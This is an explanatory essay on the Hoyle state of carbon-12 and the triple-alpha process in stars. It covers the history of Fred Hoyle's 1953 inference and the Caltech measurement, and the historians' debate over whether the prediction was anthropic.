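# The Hoyle state: was Fred Hoyle's carbon resonance an anthropic prediction?

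## What is the Hoyle state, and why do stars need it to make carbon?

The Hoyle state is an excited state of the carbon-12 nucleus, about 7.65 million electronvolts (MeV) above the nucleus's lowest-energy state, and stars make their carbon through it. In 1953 the British astronomer Fred Hoyle inferred that a state near this energy had to exist, because otherwise stars could not produce the carbon that astronomers observe. Physicists at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) then looked for the state and found it close to the energy he had inferred. The episode owes much of its fame to writers on cosmology, who since the 1980s have often cited it as the only successful prediction drawn from the existence of life. The historian Helge Kragh rejected that reading in 2010.

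### Nuclei, levels and the gap after helium

A nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, and the number after an element's name is the total of both. Carbon-12 has six of each. A nucleus can have only certain energies, called levels. The lowest is the ground state, and the others are excited states. A nucleus in an excited state soon breaks apart or drops to a lower level, usually by giving off a gamma ray (a high-energy photon). Physicists measure these energies in MeV or keV, where 1 MeV is 1,000 keV. For scale, particles in a star's core at 100 million kelvin have thermal energies of around 10 keV.

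A resonance is a sharp rise in the rate of a nuclear reaction, which runs far faster at one energy than at neighbouring energies. It occurs when the combined energy of two colliding nuclei matches an energy level of the nucleus they would form.

Stars spend most of their lives fusing hydrogen into helium-4, whose nucleus, the alpha particle, has two protons and two neutrons. Adding a proton to an alpha particle gives lithium-5, which falls apart in about 10⁻²² seconds. Joining two alpha particles gives beryllium-8, which lasts about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds. No nucleus of mass 5 or mass 8 is stable, so a star cannot build carbon from helium through a series of stable nuclei. The Big Bang made no significant amount of carbon because its densities were lower than those in stars and its temperature was suitable for only a few minutes.

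### The triple-alpha process

When a star has used up the hydrogen in its core, the core contracts and heats up. At about 100 million kelvin, according to *Science of Nuclear Fusion* (2026), alpha particles begin to fuse into carbon-12, releasing a net 7.27 MeV for every carbon nucleus. Astronomers call this the triple-alpha process, though the three alpha particles do not have to meet at the same instant.

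First, two alpha particles collide and form beryllium-8. This nucleus has 92 keV more energy than two alpha particles at rest, so the colliding pair must supply that much kinetic energy, and the nucleus splits back into two alpha particles almost at once. But in the star's dense core, new collisions replace the beryllium as fast as it disappears. Lähde, Meißner and Epelbaum (2019), in *An update on fine-tunings in the triple-alpha process*, describe the result as a transient equilibrium population. At 100 million kelvin and a density of 100,000 grams per cubic centimetre, the usual equilibrium formula gives somewhat less than one beryllium-8 nucleus for every billion alpha particles.

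Occasionally a third alpha particle strikes one of these beryllium-8 nuclei before it breaks up. To form carbon directly in its ground state, the pair would have to release more than 7 MeV during the collision, and Lähde and colleagues explain that this non-resonant route is too slow to account for the carbon and oxygen in the universe. The Hoyle state offers another route, since it lies 287 keV above the energy of beryllium-8 plus an alpha particle, within reach of the fastest particles in the hot gas. The alpha particle, the beryllium-8 nucleus and the Hoyle state all have spin zero and positive parity (written 0⁺), so a head-on collision with no angular momentum can form the state, and the only barrier is the electrical repulsion between the two nuclei.

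The energies in the table come from the 2017 evaluation by Kelley, Purcell and Sheu in *Adopted Levels, Gammas*; the level table at TUNL, a nuclear physics laboratory in North Carolina; and Lähde and colleagues.

| Configuration | Energy above the carbon-12 ground state (MeV) | Energy above three alpha particles (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoyle state of carbon-12 | 7.654 | 0.379 |
| Beryllium-8 plus an alpha particle, at rest | 7.367 | 0.092 |
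| Three alpha particles, at rest | 7.275 | 0 |
| First excited state of carbon-12 | 4.440 | −2.835 |
| Ground state of carbon-12 | 0 | −7.275 |

A threshold is the combined energy of the separate nuclei at rest. The Hoyle state lies 0.287 MeV above the threshold for beryllium-8 plus an alpha particle and 0.379 MeV above the threshold for three alpha particles, so "just above threshold" can refer to either. The 1953 papers put the state at 7.68 MeV.

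These numbers are still difficult to calculate from first principles. *Hint of universality in α-cluster nuclei* (2026) treats carbon-12 as three alpha particles with a force that acts among all three at once, and fits that force to the ground state alone. With a short-range force, the model gives a Hoyle-like state 0.359 MeV above the energy of three separate alpha particles, 5% below the measured value. With a longer range, it gives 0.160 MeV, less than half the measured value.

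### How often the carbon survives

A carbon nucleus stays in the Hoyle state for less than 10⁻¹⁶ seconds on average, and nearly always breaks up into an alpha particle and beryllium-8, which then splits into two more alpha particles. It only occasionally drops to the ground state and becomes stable carbon. When it does, it usually emits a gamma ray of 3.21 MeV, which takes it to the level at 4.44 MeV, and then another of 4.44 MeV. It cannot reach the ground state by emitting a single gamma ray, because the Hoyle state and the ground state both have spin zero and a photon has to carry off at least one unit of angular momentum. About 7 in a million nuclei in the Hoyle state go straight to the ground state by emitting an electron and a positron.

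The best recent figure for the surviving share comes from *Precise measurement of the γ-decay probability of the Hoyle state* (Sakanashi, Kawabata and colleagues, October 2025). At a laboratory in Romania, the team fired alpha particles at a thin carbon foil for about 90 hours and recorded 7.6 million excitations of the Hoyle state. They then looked for events in which they detected the scattered alpha particle, the recoiling carbon nucleus and a gamma ray together. This removed most of the false signals, because carbon that breaks into three alpha particles gives off no gamma ray. They found that 4.07 (± 0.28) in every 10,000 Hoyle-state nuclei become stable carbon, or roughly one in 2,500.

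That agrees with the 4.16 in 10,000 that Kelley and colleagues recommended in 2017, which looks safe despite two higher results since then. In 2020, Kibédi and colleagues reported 6.2 in 10,000. Paulsen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A saga on the γ-decay branching ratio of the Hoyle state*, repeated the measurement in Oslo and got 4.1. They also reanalysed the 2020 data and got 4.6, with an uncertainty of 0.6. Most of the excess had come from event selection. The energy window around a gamma-ray peak also let in genuine events from the smooth background beneath the peak, and the 2020 analysis had not allowed for them when estimating detector efficiency. The other high result, from 2021, was about four and a half times the recommended value. Sakanashi and colleagues suspect that chance coincidences inflated it.

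### What sets the rate

Physicists can calculate the speed of the whole process without following individual collisions. Alpha particles, beryllium-8 and the Hoyle state form and break up so quickly that they stay in balance, and the few nuclei that leak away into stable carbon hardly disturb it. The carbon rate is therefore the number of nuclei in the Hoyle state at any moment, multiplied by the rate at which each one settles, as *Frontiers in Nuclear Astrophysics* (2016) also sets out. In the form that Lähde and colleagues use, with the alpha particle's mass written as M, the formula is

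$$r = 3^{3/2}\,N^{3}\left(\frac{2\pi\hbar^{2}}{M k T}\right)^{3}\frac{\Gamma}{\hbar}\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{E}{kT}\right)$$

Here r is the number of carbon nuclei made per unit of volume and time, N is the number of alpha particles per unit of volume, and T is the temperature. The Boltzmann constant k converts temperature to energy, and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Γ, the radiative width, is about 0.0037 electronvolts, and Γ divided by ħ is the rate at which a nucleus in the Hoyle state drops towards the ground state. E is the height of the Hoyle state above three alpha particles, 0.379 MeV. This height is used instead of the 0.287 MeV above beryllium-8 plus an alpha particle because the gas has to supply the energy for both steps, 92 keV for the beryllium and 287 keV for the carbon.

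For a given density of helium, the dependence on temperature comes down to

$$r \propto T^{-3}\exp\!\left(-\frac{E}{kT}\right)$$

The factor T⁻³ falls as the gas gets hotter, because heat gives three particles more ways to move separately and so makes them less likely to combine. The exponential, which reflects how rarely the gas concentrates an energy E in one place, rises much faster. At 100 million kelvin, kT is 8.6 keV, E is 44 times as large, and the exponential is a little under 10⁻¹⁹. Near that temperature the rate grows roughly as the 41st power of T, so a core that is 1% hotter makes carbon about 50% faster. The rate is only proportional to Γ, so a 50% error in the surviving share, such as the 2020 result would have implied, would change the carbon rate by about 50%, whereas a modest change in E would change it many times over. *Dependence of the triple-alpha process on the fundamental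 constants of nature* (2013) therefore treats E as the reaction's main control parameter.

The formula holds at temperatures where the Hoyle state dominates, which Paulsen and colleagues put at 100 million to 2 billion kelvin. In cooler gas the direct, non-resonant reaction dominates, and in hotter gas higher levels of carbon-12 start to contribute.

The carbon must also survive while the star burns its remaining helium. A carbon-12 nucleus can capture another alpha particle, emit a gamma ray and become oxygen-16. Oxygen-16 has a level at 7.119 MeV, but a carbon-12 nucleus and an alpha particle at rest already have a combined energy of 7.162 MeV. Their motion can only add to that energy, so this level cannot make the capture resonant. If the level were slightly higher, stars would turn almost all their carbon into oxygen. Instead, a star finishes burning helium with both elements, in proportions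 that depend on the two reaction rates and the temperature of the core. A shift in the Hoyle state would therefore affect oxygen as well as carbon.

### The anthropic principle

Because all known life depends on carbon, the Hoyle state became an example in arguments about observers. The term now used for those arguments, "anthropic principle", did not exist in 1953. Kragh (2010), in *The Road to the Anthropic Principle*, dates the term to 12 September 1973, when the theoretical physicist Brandon Carter spoke at a meeting in Cracow for the 500th anniversary of Copernicus's birth. The lecture appeared in print in 1974.

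In *Large Number Coincidences and the Anthropic Principle in Cosmology*, Carter gave the name "anthropic principle" to the idea that what we can expect to observe is "restricted by the conditions necessary for our presence as observers". He was objecting to an exaggerated version of Copernicus's lesson, which holds that our situation must be typical in every respect because the Earth has no central place.

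Under the weak form of the principle, our place and time in the universe must be compatible with our existence. Carter's example came from the Princeton physicist Robert Dicke, who had asked in 1961 why the age of the universe is close to the lifetime of a typical star. Observers should expect to find themselves at a time after stars have made the heavy elements that life seems to need ("carbon is required to make physicists", in Dicke's words) but before most stars have stopped shining.

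The strong form holds that the universe as a whole, including its fundamental constants, "must be such as to admit the creation of observers" at some point in its history. Kragh finds the word "must" problematic because it can suggest that the universe was obliged to produce us. Carter's own gloss adapts Descartes (*cogito ergo mundus talis est*, "I think, therefore the world is such as it is"). It fits a milder reading, in which "must" marks an inference from our existence to constants that permit it. His nuclear example was the strong force, which binds protons and neutrons. If it were somewhat weaker, hydrogen would be the only element. Carter does not mention Hoyle or the carbon level in the paper.

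An anthropic prediction infers something unknown from the existence of life or observers. For carbon, the argument would be that we exist and consist largely of carbon compounds, so stars must have made carbon, and carbon-12 must therefore have an energy level that nobody has yet established. Philosophers and historians disagree about whether the label requires that somebody actually reasoned this way or only that somebody could have. Carter used "prediction" in the looser sense. He argued that physicists could in principle have predicted certain numerical coincidences in cosmology before observing them, but the coincidences he discussed were already well known.

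An anthropic explanation starts from a value that is already known and accounts for it by noting that observers could only find themselves where it holds. On this account, we find the Hoyle state at 7.65 MeV because we would not exist if the level were somewhere quite different. Carter thought that this kind of explanation could be complete for the weak form of the anthropic principle, because the universe does contain other times and places, most of them without observers. To extend it to the constants of nature, he suggested, "as a last resort", a "world ensemble" of many universes with every combination of constants, of which observers could see only the habitable few. Without such an ensemble, even a successful inference from our existence to a constant's value does not explain why the constant has that value, and Carter said that he would be happier with a deeper mathematical theory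 that derived it. Kragh illustrates the worry with the ozone layer. Advanced life would not have evolved on Earth without ozone to block ultraviolet light, which explains the ozone in a sense, but does not explain how it got there.

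## How did Hoyle infer the energy level, and how was it confirmed?

In 1939 the physicist Hans Bethe showed how stars could get their energy from a cycle of reactions in which carbon acts as a catalyst, but he assumed the carbon was already present. He estimated how often three alpha particles would collide and fuse into carbon, and found the yield negligible unless the temperature was around a billion kelvin, about fifty times his figure for the centre of the Sun. Kragh, in *When is a prediction anthropic?*, points out that Bethe limited this conclusion to "present conditions", meaning those in ordinary stars still burning hydrogen.

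In the late 1940s, Enrico Fermi and Anthony Turkevich tried to rescue George Gamow's proposal that the Big Bang had made all the elements. They calculated that tritium (hydrogen-3) and helium-4 could make enough lithium-7 to cross the gap at mass 5 only if the reaction had a resonance at about 400 keV or closer. Experiments had shown no such resonance, so they gave up on this route. Hoyle later reasoned in much the same way about carbon, but he asked for a new experiment.

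### Red giants and Salpeter's rate

In 1951 Ernst Öpik, an Estonian astronomer working in Ireland, applied the triple-alpha process to red giants, which are old, swollen stars that have used up the hydrogen in their cores. He calculated that at about 400 million kelvin nearly all the helium would turn into carbon. But he allowed the third alpha particle only about 10⁻²⁰ seconds to arrive, the time two alpha particles take to pass through each other. Beryllium-8 lasts some ten thousand times longer than that. According to *Who Discovered the Hoyle Level?* (Shaviv, 2015), Öpik later compared his formula with its successor and found that the successor gave more than 10¹³ times as much energy at similar temperatures.

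Hans Bethe sent Edwin Salpeter, a young theorist, to Caltech's Kellogg Radiation Laboratory for the summer of 1951. William Fowler and his colleagues there had just found that the unstable nucleus beryllium-8 has only 89 ± 5 keV more energy than two separate alpha particles. A group at Los Alamos had found 103 ± 10 keV. Salpeter realized that because this difference was so small, a red giant's core would always contain a little beryllium-8 for a third alpha particle to hit. His 1952 paper gave an energy output that rose as the 18th power of the temperature near 200 million kelvin.

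Salpeter included the resonance in the first step, where beryllium forms, but assumed none in the second. He warned that nobody knew the energy levels of carbon-12 well enough, and that the true rate could be ten times lower than his estimate or as much as 1,000 times higher. Fifty years later he said that he had lacked "the chutzpah (or guts)" to think about levels that nobody had found.

### Hoyle's argument

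Hoyle spent the first three months of 1953 at Caltech, with an office in the Kellogg laboratory. He had argued since 1946 that stars make the heavier elements, and he thought Salpeter's rate was too slow for real stars. Allan Sandage and Martin Schwarzschild had published models in 1952 in which a red giant's core could be as cool as 110 million kelvin when helium began to burn. By Salpeter's formula, the process would run nearly 50,000 times more slowly there than at 200 million kelvin. In Caltech Archives' *William Alfred Fowler Oral History Interview*, recorded mostly in 1983 and 1984, Fowler remembered this mismatch as the reason Hoyle wanted a resonance.

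When Hoyle recalled the problem in 1986, he emphasized oxygen, saying he could not make enough carbon because it "kept slipping away into oxygen as it was produced". Publications from the time support his account, since he and his co-authors based their 1953 announcement on the observed proportions of helium, carbon and oxygen. The oxygen problem is connected to the core's temperature, though, because the calculation of those proportions depends on that temperature.

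He set out the argument in Hoyle's *On Nuclear Reactions Occurring in Very Hot Stars* (1954), where it forms one part of a much larger account of the elements from carbon to nickel. Because new carbon can capture another alpha particle and become oxygen, the amount left when the helium runs out depends on how fast the star destroys carbon compared with how fast it makes it. Hoyle expressed this as a single number:

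$$\kappa = A\,\frac{\text{rate of }(^{12}\mathrm{C}+\alpha\rightarrow{}^{16}\mathrm{O})}{\text{rate of }(3\alpha\rightarrow{}^{12}\mathrm{C})}$$

The numerical factor A is chosen so that the interesting values of κ are not far from 1. If κ is much larger than 1, the star ends up with oxygen and almost no carbon. According to Shaviv, when κ is 1/9, a third of the helium becomes carbon, which leaves half as much carbon as oxygen. With Salpeter's rate for carbon production, κ came out far too large. Hoyle could lower it only by assuming that carbon production was much faster, as it would be with a resonance in the second step.

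Making carbon faster would not have helped if the step from carbon to oxygen had also been resonant. Hoyle checked the known energy levels of oxygen-16. The nearest, then put at 7.10 MeV, lay just below the 7.16 MeV threshold for carbon-12 plus an alpha particle, so it could not make the capture resonant.

Experimenters had already established this level. In 1950 three physicists measured it at 7.10 ± 0.02 MeV, from gamma rays that follow the decay of nitrogen-16. An earlier experiment had given 7.15 MeV, which would have put the level barely below the combined energy of carbon-12 and helium-4. The oxygen level was therefore an input to Hoyle's argument, although some later writers have claimed it was a second prediction.

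### From abundances to an energy

To find the position of the carbon level, Hoyle ran the calculation backwards and asked which energy would give the observed abundances. Let E be the height of the level above beryllium-8 plus an alpha particle. (The rate formula in the previous section used the height above three alpha particles, which is larger by the beryllium's 92 keV.) A higher level makes carbon production slower by the factor exp(−E/kT), so the ratio of destruction to production grows with E:

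$$\kappa \propto \exp\!\left(+\frac{E}{kT}\right)$$

Shaviv prints the exponent with a minus sign, which must be a mistake, because a minus sign would mean that raising the energy level left more carbon behind. According to Shaviv, Hoyle's solution was a temperature of 140 million kelvin and an E of 0.33 MeV, which puts the level 7.705 MeV above the ground state of carbon-12.

Because of the exponential, the inferred energy is more precise than the rough astronomical data might suggest. At 140 million kelvin, kT is about 12 keV. According to Shaviv, values of κ from 1/3 to 1/15, a factor of five, cover the observed carbon abundance. Changing κ by that factor requires moving the level by kT times the natural logarithm of 5, or about 19 keV.

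The same logarithm reduces the effect of other uncertainties. Kragh reports that Hoyle arrived at a carbon-to-oxygen ratio of 1:3, in agreement with estimates from stellar spectra, while Shaviv says he aimed for 1:2. This disagreement has little effect on the inferred level, because even a factor of two in κ shifts it by only 8 keV. The rate at which carbon captures alpha particles was more uncertain. Experiments in 1974 and 1982 found it to be about 3 and 4.5 times, respectively, the value then standard in stellar models. An error of that size in Hoyle's rate would have shifted his level by 13 to 18 keV.

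Temperature has a more direct effect. A 10% error in T would shift the inferred level by 10% of E, or 33 keV, if the two rates depended on temperature only through the exponential. The most important other effect of temperature is that hotter alpha particles get through carbon's electrical repulsion more easily, so destruction speeds up along with production. Including the standard formula for this effect reduces the shift to roughly 15 keV.

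Hoyle's calculation could place the level to within a few tens of keV, provided that its assumptions were right. His value of 0.33 MeV above the energy of beryllium-8 plus an alpha particle was about 43 keV higher than the modern value of 0.287 MeV. An error of that size changes the rate of carbon production by a factor of about 35 in a star at 140 million kelvin, but the estimate was close enough for a nuclear physicist looking for a line in a spectrum.

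### The search at Caltech

Hoyle took the question to the experimenters down the hall. Ward Whaling, who led the search, described it in the *Ward Whaling Oral History Interview* (Caltech Archives, 1999). The group checked the energy-level charts that their colleague Thomas Lauritsen kept. Someone had once pencilled in a carbon-12 level at about 7.4 MeV, but Lauritsen had erased it after others failed to see it. The level was not quite at the energy Hoyle needed, but the group decided to look.

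Whaling worked with William Wenzel, who had built the accelerator they used; Noel Dunbar, a visitor from Australia; and Ralph Pixley, a graduate student. They fired deuterons, which consist of one proton and one neutron, at nitrogen-14. The two nuclei combine and then split into carbon-12 and an alpha particle. The reaction releases a fixed amount of energy, so if the carbon is left in an excited state, the alpha particle has correspondingly less. Each level of carbon-12 produces its own group of alpha particles, and the group's energy gives the energy of the level.

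The team measured those energies with a magnetic spectrometer, which bends charged particles by an amount that depends on their momentum. The magnet weighed several tons and was in a different room from the accelerator, so the team put it on a steel plate, laid hundreds of tennis balls underneath and rolled it about 25 yards down the corridor, while graduate students threw the balls from the back to the front.

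The experimenters found a level at 7.68 ± 0.03 MeV, with a width of less than 25 keV. Hoyle, Dunbar, Wenzel and Whaling announced it at the American Physical Society meeting in Albuquerque in September 1953. Hoyle had left Caltech five months earlier, and the experimenters wrote the abstract. Whaling recalled that they wrote to Hoyle and asked to add his name because the idea had been his. The full report, by Dunbar, Pixley, Wenzel and Whaling, came out in *Physical Review* in November. They thanked Hoyle for pointing out the level's "astrophysical significance" but did not explain it.

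The participants later disagreed about how this began. Fowler liked to tell how he had brushed off a "funny little man" who wanted the laboratory to drop its important work. In the Caltech Archives interview, he again said that he and the Lauritsens had been busy and had told Hoyle to go away. They had thought the stellar temperatures might be wrong. Hoyle instead remembered a long technical discussion of whether earlier experiments could have missed the state. Whaling's account fits either version, because Fowler also said that Whaling had sat in on one of the conversations and taken up the idea himself. Hoyle remembered the work taking about ten days, Whaling remembered three months, and Charles Barnes, another Kellogg physicist, remembered "a few weeks". Kragh, who collected these figures, warns against relying on any of them.

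### Could the state make stable carbon?

The level needed a suitable spin and parity as well as the right energy. An alpha particle and a beryllium-8 nucleus both have zero spin, and they can form a state only if its spin and parity are both even or both odd. A level with zero spin and odd parity, for example, could not have helped produce carbon in stars. The state also needed some chance of dropping to the ground state before it broke up again.

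Hoyle did not predict the level's spin and parity, and the 1953 experiment did not measure them. Shaviv considers the prediction much weaker because, he says, Hoyle never mentioned requirements on spin and parity. That is not entirely fair, since in a passage of the 1954 paper that Kragh quotes, Hoyle made his conclusion conditional on the reaction's not being "forbidden by strict selection rules".

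Charles Cook, Fowler, Charles Lauritsen and Thomas Lauritsen settled most of this in a 1957 paper. Nobody can make a target of beryllium-8, so they studied the reaction in reverse. They produced boron-12, a radioactive isotope that decays into carbon-12. Most of the decays go straight to the ground state, but 1.3% go to the level Hoyle needed, and the team detected the alpha particles released when carbon-12 in that state broke up. Nuclear reactions are reversible, so three alpha particles can also combine to form the state.

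They measured the level at 7.653 ± 0.008 MeV, almost exactly the modern value, and concluded that its spin and parity were most likely 0⁺. Before their work, published estimates of how often the state emitted an alpha particle had ranged from well under 50% to more than 97%. Fowler said that he was showing early results in Cambridge in 1954, and that the precise energy took longer. Salpeter published a new rate for the triple-alpha process alongside their paper. A Japanese group had already calculated in 1956 that the resonance made the process about a million times faster than in Salpeter's 1952 estimate, far more than the factor of 1,000 he had allowed for.

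### How new was the prediction?

For more than a decade before Hoyle's prediction, physicists had reported a level in this region in some experiments and failed to find it in others. Popular accounts often leave this out and say that Hoyle predicted the level against all the evidence of the time. The table draws on the histories by Kragh and Shaviv.

| Year | Experimenters or compilers | Method | Level reported between 7 and 8 MeV |
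|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | Holloway and Moore | Deuterons on nitrogen-14 | 7.62 MeV |
| 1950 | Guier and Roberts | Alpha particles on beryllium-9 | 7.8 MeV; absent when they repeated the work |
| 1950 | Terrell | Alpha particles on beryllium-9 | None |
| 1951 | Malm and Buechner | Deuterons on nitrogen-14 | None |
| 1952 | Johnson | Deuterons on boron-11 | None |
| 1952 | Ajzenberg and Lauritsen | Compilation of earlier data | 7.5 MeV |
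| June 1953 | Beghian and colleagues | Alpha particles on beryllium-9, gamma rays detected | 7.59 MeV |
| November 1953 | Dunbar and colleagues | Deuterons on nitrogen-14 | 7.68 ± 0.03 MeV |

False energy levels were common enough to make everybody cautious. In a 1972 American Institute of Physics interview, William Fowler recalled that the Kellogg group's own early cloud-chamber work had turned up more levels than exist, because of measurement errors and small samples.

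The 1952 compilation came from the Kellogg laboratory itself. It was submitted in October 1951, the same month Salpeter submitted the paper that assumed no resonance. Shaviv concludes that Salpeter and the compilers didn't know what the other was doing. Hoyle and his co-authors knew about the compilation by September 1953 and cited its 7.5 MeV level in their abstract.

Whaling's group did not mention the experiment by Beghian and colleagues. Caltech's obituary of Whaling credits his group with the first experimental confirmation of the state, but Beghian's team had submitted their result in April 1953 and published it in June. They had also detected gamma rays of 3.16 and 4.43 MeV, which indicated how the state becomes stable carbon. But Beghian's team were not testing Hoyle's idea, and their result came out after he had left Caltech, so it cannot have prompted his prediction.

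The American astrophysicist David Arnett has argued that Hoyle predicted "that the newly expunged level would be real", rather than predicting a new level, and Shaviv calls the Caltech result a rediscovery. Kragh replies that Hoyle's reasoning did not depend on the earlier reports, that Hoyle's figure was definite while theirs conflicted, and that none of the suggested levels lay above 7.5 MeV. The last point is wrong, because Kragh's own account includes the 1940 measurement of 7.62 MeV. That measurement was closer to the modern value of 7.654 MeV than Hoyle's figure of 7.705 MeV was.

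Kragh's point about independence is much stronger. A physicist looking at the charts in early 1953 had no good reason to prefer the experiments that had found a level to those that had not, and Malm and Buechner's search, which was more precise than the 1940 work, had found nothing. Hoyle supplied a reason from outside nuclear physics, and his value for the energy did not depend on the disputed data. The exact value mattered because, in a star at 140 million kelvin, carbon would form about 140 times faster with a level at 7.62 MeV than with one at 7.68 MeV. Kragh does think the earlier hints may have encouraged Hoyle to look at the problem, which seems likely enough, since Hoyle worked a few doors away from the charts.

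The exact energy Hoyle predicted before the measurement is harder to establish, because he published no figure until the experiment was over. The abstract of September 1953 gives 7.68 MeV as both the energy required by the abundances and the energy the team found. Paul Seeger's Caltech thesis (1963) cites the 1954 paper for a prediction of 7.70 MeV, in line with Shaviv's 7.705. Whaling, 46 years after the experiment, remembered roughly 7.6. There is little doubt that Hoyle asked for the search beforehand, since three of the experimenters put their names to an abstract entitled "A State in C¹² Predicted from Astrophysical Evidence". The matching figures in that abstract are weaker evidence of how exact his prediction was, because it was written after the measurement.

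## Was it an anthropic prediction?

Hoyle and his co-authors did not mention life in their 1953 papers, nor did Hoyle in his longer account of 1954. *Nuclear Astrophysics of Worlds in the String Landscape* points out that the abstract of September 1953, which anthropic writers often cite as the source of the idea, reports only the fit to the observed abundances and the discovery of the level.

That does not settle what Hoyle was thinking, because physicists rarely explain in a journal why a question first interested them. Kragh's study *An anthropic myth*, published in a history journal, therefore follows what Hoyle wrote about life and nuclear physics over the next four decades.

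### What Hoyle wrote about life

In 1957 Hoyle gave a lecture on science and religion in the University Church in Cambridge. He considered whether someone had designed the laws of nuclear physics to promote the origin of complex atoms, and perhaps of life. He found the idea appealing but did not clearly endorse it. He did not use the carbon level as an example, though it would have been an obvious one. The lecture shows that he was thinking about life and nuclear physics together four years after the prediction. But if he had found the level by reasoning from the existence of life, this lecture would have been a natural place to say so.

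The earliest link Kragh found is in Hoyle's 1965 book *Galaxies, Nuclei, and Quasars*. Hoyle went through the levels of beryllium-8, carbon-12 and oxygen-16 and asked what the world would be like if they lay elsewhere. If carbon were more abundant than oxygen, he thought, a big graphite planet would lie nearest to the Sun. Without the resonance there would be very little carbon, and if carbon were scarce compared with oxygen, living creatures would probably never have developed. He repeated the comment in a textbook in 1975. He did not suggest in either book that such thoughts had led him to the level in 1953.

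### How the label arrived

The early anthropic writers did not claim the prediction as anthropic either. Dicke, who observed in 1961 that physicists require carbon, did not mention it, nor did Carter when he named the principle. According to Kragh, the carbon level first appeared in an explicitly anthropic setting in a *Nature* survey by Bernard Carr and Martin Rees, *The anthropic principle and the structure of the physical world* (1979). But they concluded that the principle was "entirely post hoc" and had not predicted any feature of the universe. In 1982 Carr wrote that predicting a coincidence would be much more impressive, and regretted that nobody had done so. He knew about Hoyle's prediction, as other astrophysicists did, but did not count it as an example.

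The label caught on within a few years. John Barrow described the prediction as anthropic in 1981, without saying that Hoyle had been thinking of life. In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), Barrow and Frank Tipler wrote of "Hoyle's anthropic prediction" and said that Hoyle "realized" the levels were necessary for our existence, which readers would naturally take to mean that he realized it in the early 1950s. John Gribbin and Rees went further in *Cosmic Coincidences* (1989), calling the prediction "in a class of its own" among anthropic arguments. They also put in quotation marks a sentence Hoyle never said, in which he reasons from our existence to a level at 7.6 MeV. They introduced it with the words "in effect", but many readers must have missed the warning. The book presented Hoyle's prediction as the only genuine case, although Rees had also co-written the earlier survey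 that found no anthropic predictions.

Kragh also counted citations of the two 1953 papers. Other authors cited them 8 times between 1953 and 1981, but 62 times between 1982 and 2009, a period of almost the same length. He attributes the rise to the growing popularity of the anthropic principle. The timing fits this explanation, but the count cannot show why each author cited the papers, and scientists were also publishing far more by then.

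### Hoyle changes his mind

By 1980 Hoyle had read Carr and Rees, and he asked in print whether the positions of the carbon and oxygen levels were an accident. His best-known answer is usually dated to 1982, when a review journal published it, but it had already appeared in Caltech's magazine, in *The Universe* (Hoyle 1981). He wrote that anyone who wanted stars to make roughly equal amounts of carbon and oxygen would have to fix these two levels about where they are. He was inclined to think that "a superintellect has monkeyed with physics", and with chemistry and biology too.

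Kragh remarks that Hoyle did not specifically refer to life here. That is too strict for at least the 1981 essay, where the passage ends a long argument that enzymes and living cells are too improbable to have arisen by chance. But Hoyle was arguing for design, and he said only that the relation between the two levels had intrigued him and Fowler since 1953, not that life had led him to the carbon level.

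Hoyle was slow to accept the anthropic label. At a conference in Venice in 1987, he complained that the anthropic principle "has the problem inverted", because the real puzzle was how life began. At the next Venice conference, in 1989, he said that anyone who draws a falsifiable prediction from our existence is using the strong form of the principle. The carbon level would have suited this definition well, and another speaker, Hubert Reeves, used it as an example. Hoyle instead offered a prediction about the microwave background, the faint radiation that fills space, in support of his steady-state theory of the universe.

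In his 1994 autobiography, Hoyle finally called the carbon prediction an early application of what had become known as the anthropic principle. In a 1999 article with his former student Chandra Wickramasinghe, which had circulated since 1991, he wrote that "one could say" it was an example of the weak form of the principle. They explained that the level was necessary for stars to make carbon and oxygen in about equal amounts, "as they are in living systems". But in 1953 Hoyle and his co-authors had used the proportions observed in the cosmos. By citing the proportions in living things instead, the later account makes the original argument look more biological than it was.

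### The evidence that life was in his mind

Several writers have nevertheless claimed that Hoyle reasoned from the existence of life in 1953. In Simon Mitton's 2005 biography, Hoyle tells his Caltech colleagues that, since we are carbon-based life, the stars must have a highly effective way of making carbon. Jane Gregory's biography, from the same year, attributes a similar thought to him. Kragh considers both books well researched but knows of no document that supports either account. A 2003 *Guardian* article describes Fowler as amazed that anyone would predict a nuclear level from the existence of human beings. In the interview Kragh quotes, Fowler instead remembered being sceptical that a theorist and steady-state cosmologist should ask about the carbon nucleus.

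Shaviv, writing five years after Kragh's study, also attributes to Hoyle the argument that life should not exist if stars destroy carbon faster than they make it. Shaviv cites no document for this, and his own reconstruction of Hoyle's calculation does not involve life. He also says that Hoyle's prediction gave rise to the anthropic principle, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that Carter did not mention the prediction in 1974.

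The label is still used in technical work too. *Alpha Clustering and the stellar nucleosynthesis of carbon* presents Hoyle's prediction as the only known use of the anthropic principle to predict a laboratory result. *Searching for variations in the fine-structure constant and the proton-to-electron mass ratio* (2012) calls it "perhaps the only known good prediction" of that kind.

The only support for the idea that Hoyle was thinking about life in early 1953 comes from recollections and retellings made decades later, after the anthropic principle had become popular. The calculation he published did not need any assumption about life. We still cannot rule out that he thought about life at the time and left no record of it.

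### What counts as an anthropic prediction?

Some defenders of the label think Hoyle's motives don't matter. The philosopher John Leslie, in *Anthropic Prediction* (1994), defines anthropic predictions as those "encouraged by the anthropic principle, even if not dictated by it", and allows that somebody could have made one before the principle had a name. The cosmologist Andrei Linde and, by 2006, Carter himself also described the carbon case as anthropic. They treated the argument as anthropic in effect, without defining the term or saying what had motivated Hoyle.

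| Standard | What makes a prediction anthropic | Verdict on 1953 |
|---|---|---|
| Kragh | The existence of life led to the inference or inspired it, and the result was unknown | Not anthropic |
| Leslie | Anthropic considerations encouraged the prediction | Anthropic in his view, but not on the surviving evidence |
| Linde and Carter, as Kragh reads them | One can reconstruct the argument as an inference from the existence of observers | Anthropic |

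The first two standards are more alike than they look, because "inspired" and "encouraged" both describe what moved the person who made the prediction. Leslie accepts this and argues that Hoyle was confident about the levels largely because he thought that they varied from place to place and that we could exist only where they were suitable. But Leslie's evidence comes from Hoyle's 1965 book, and Kragh is surely right to object that a remark made twelve years later cannot show what encouraged Hoyle in 1953. Leslie also credits Hoyle with a second anthropic prediction, that oxygen-16 would have no resonance to destroy the carbon, although Hoyle had taken the position of the relevant oxygen level from existing measurements.

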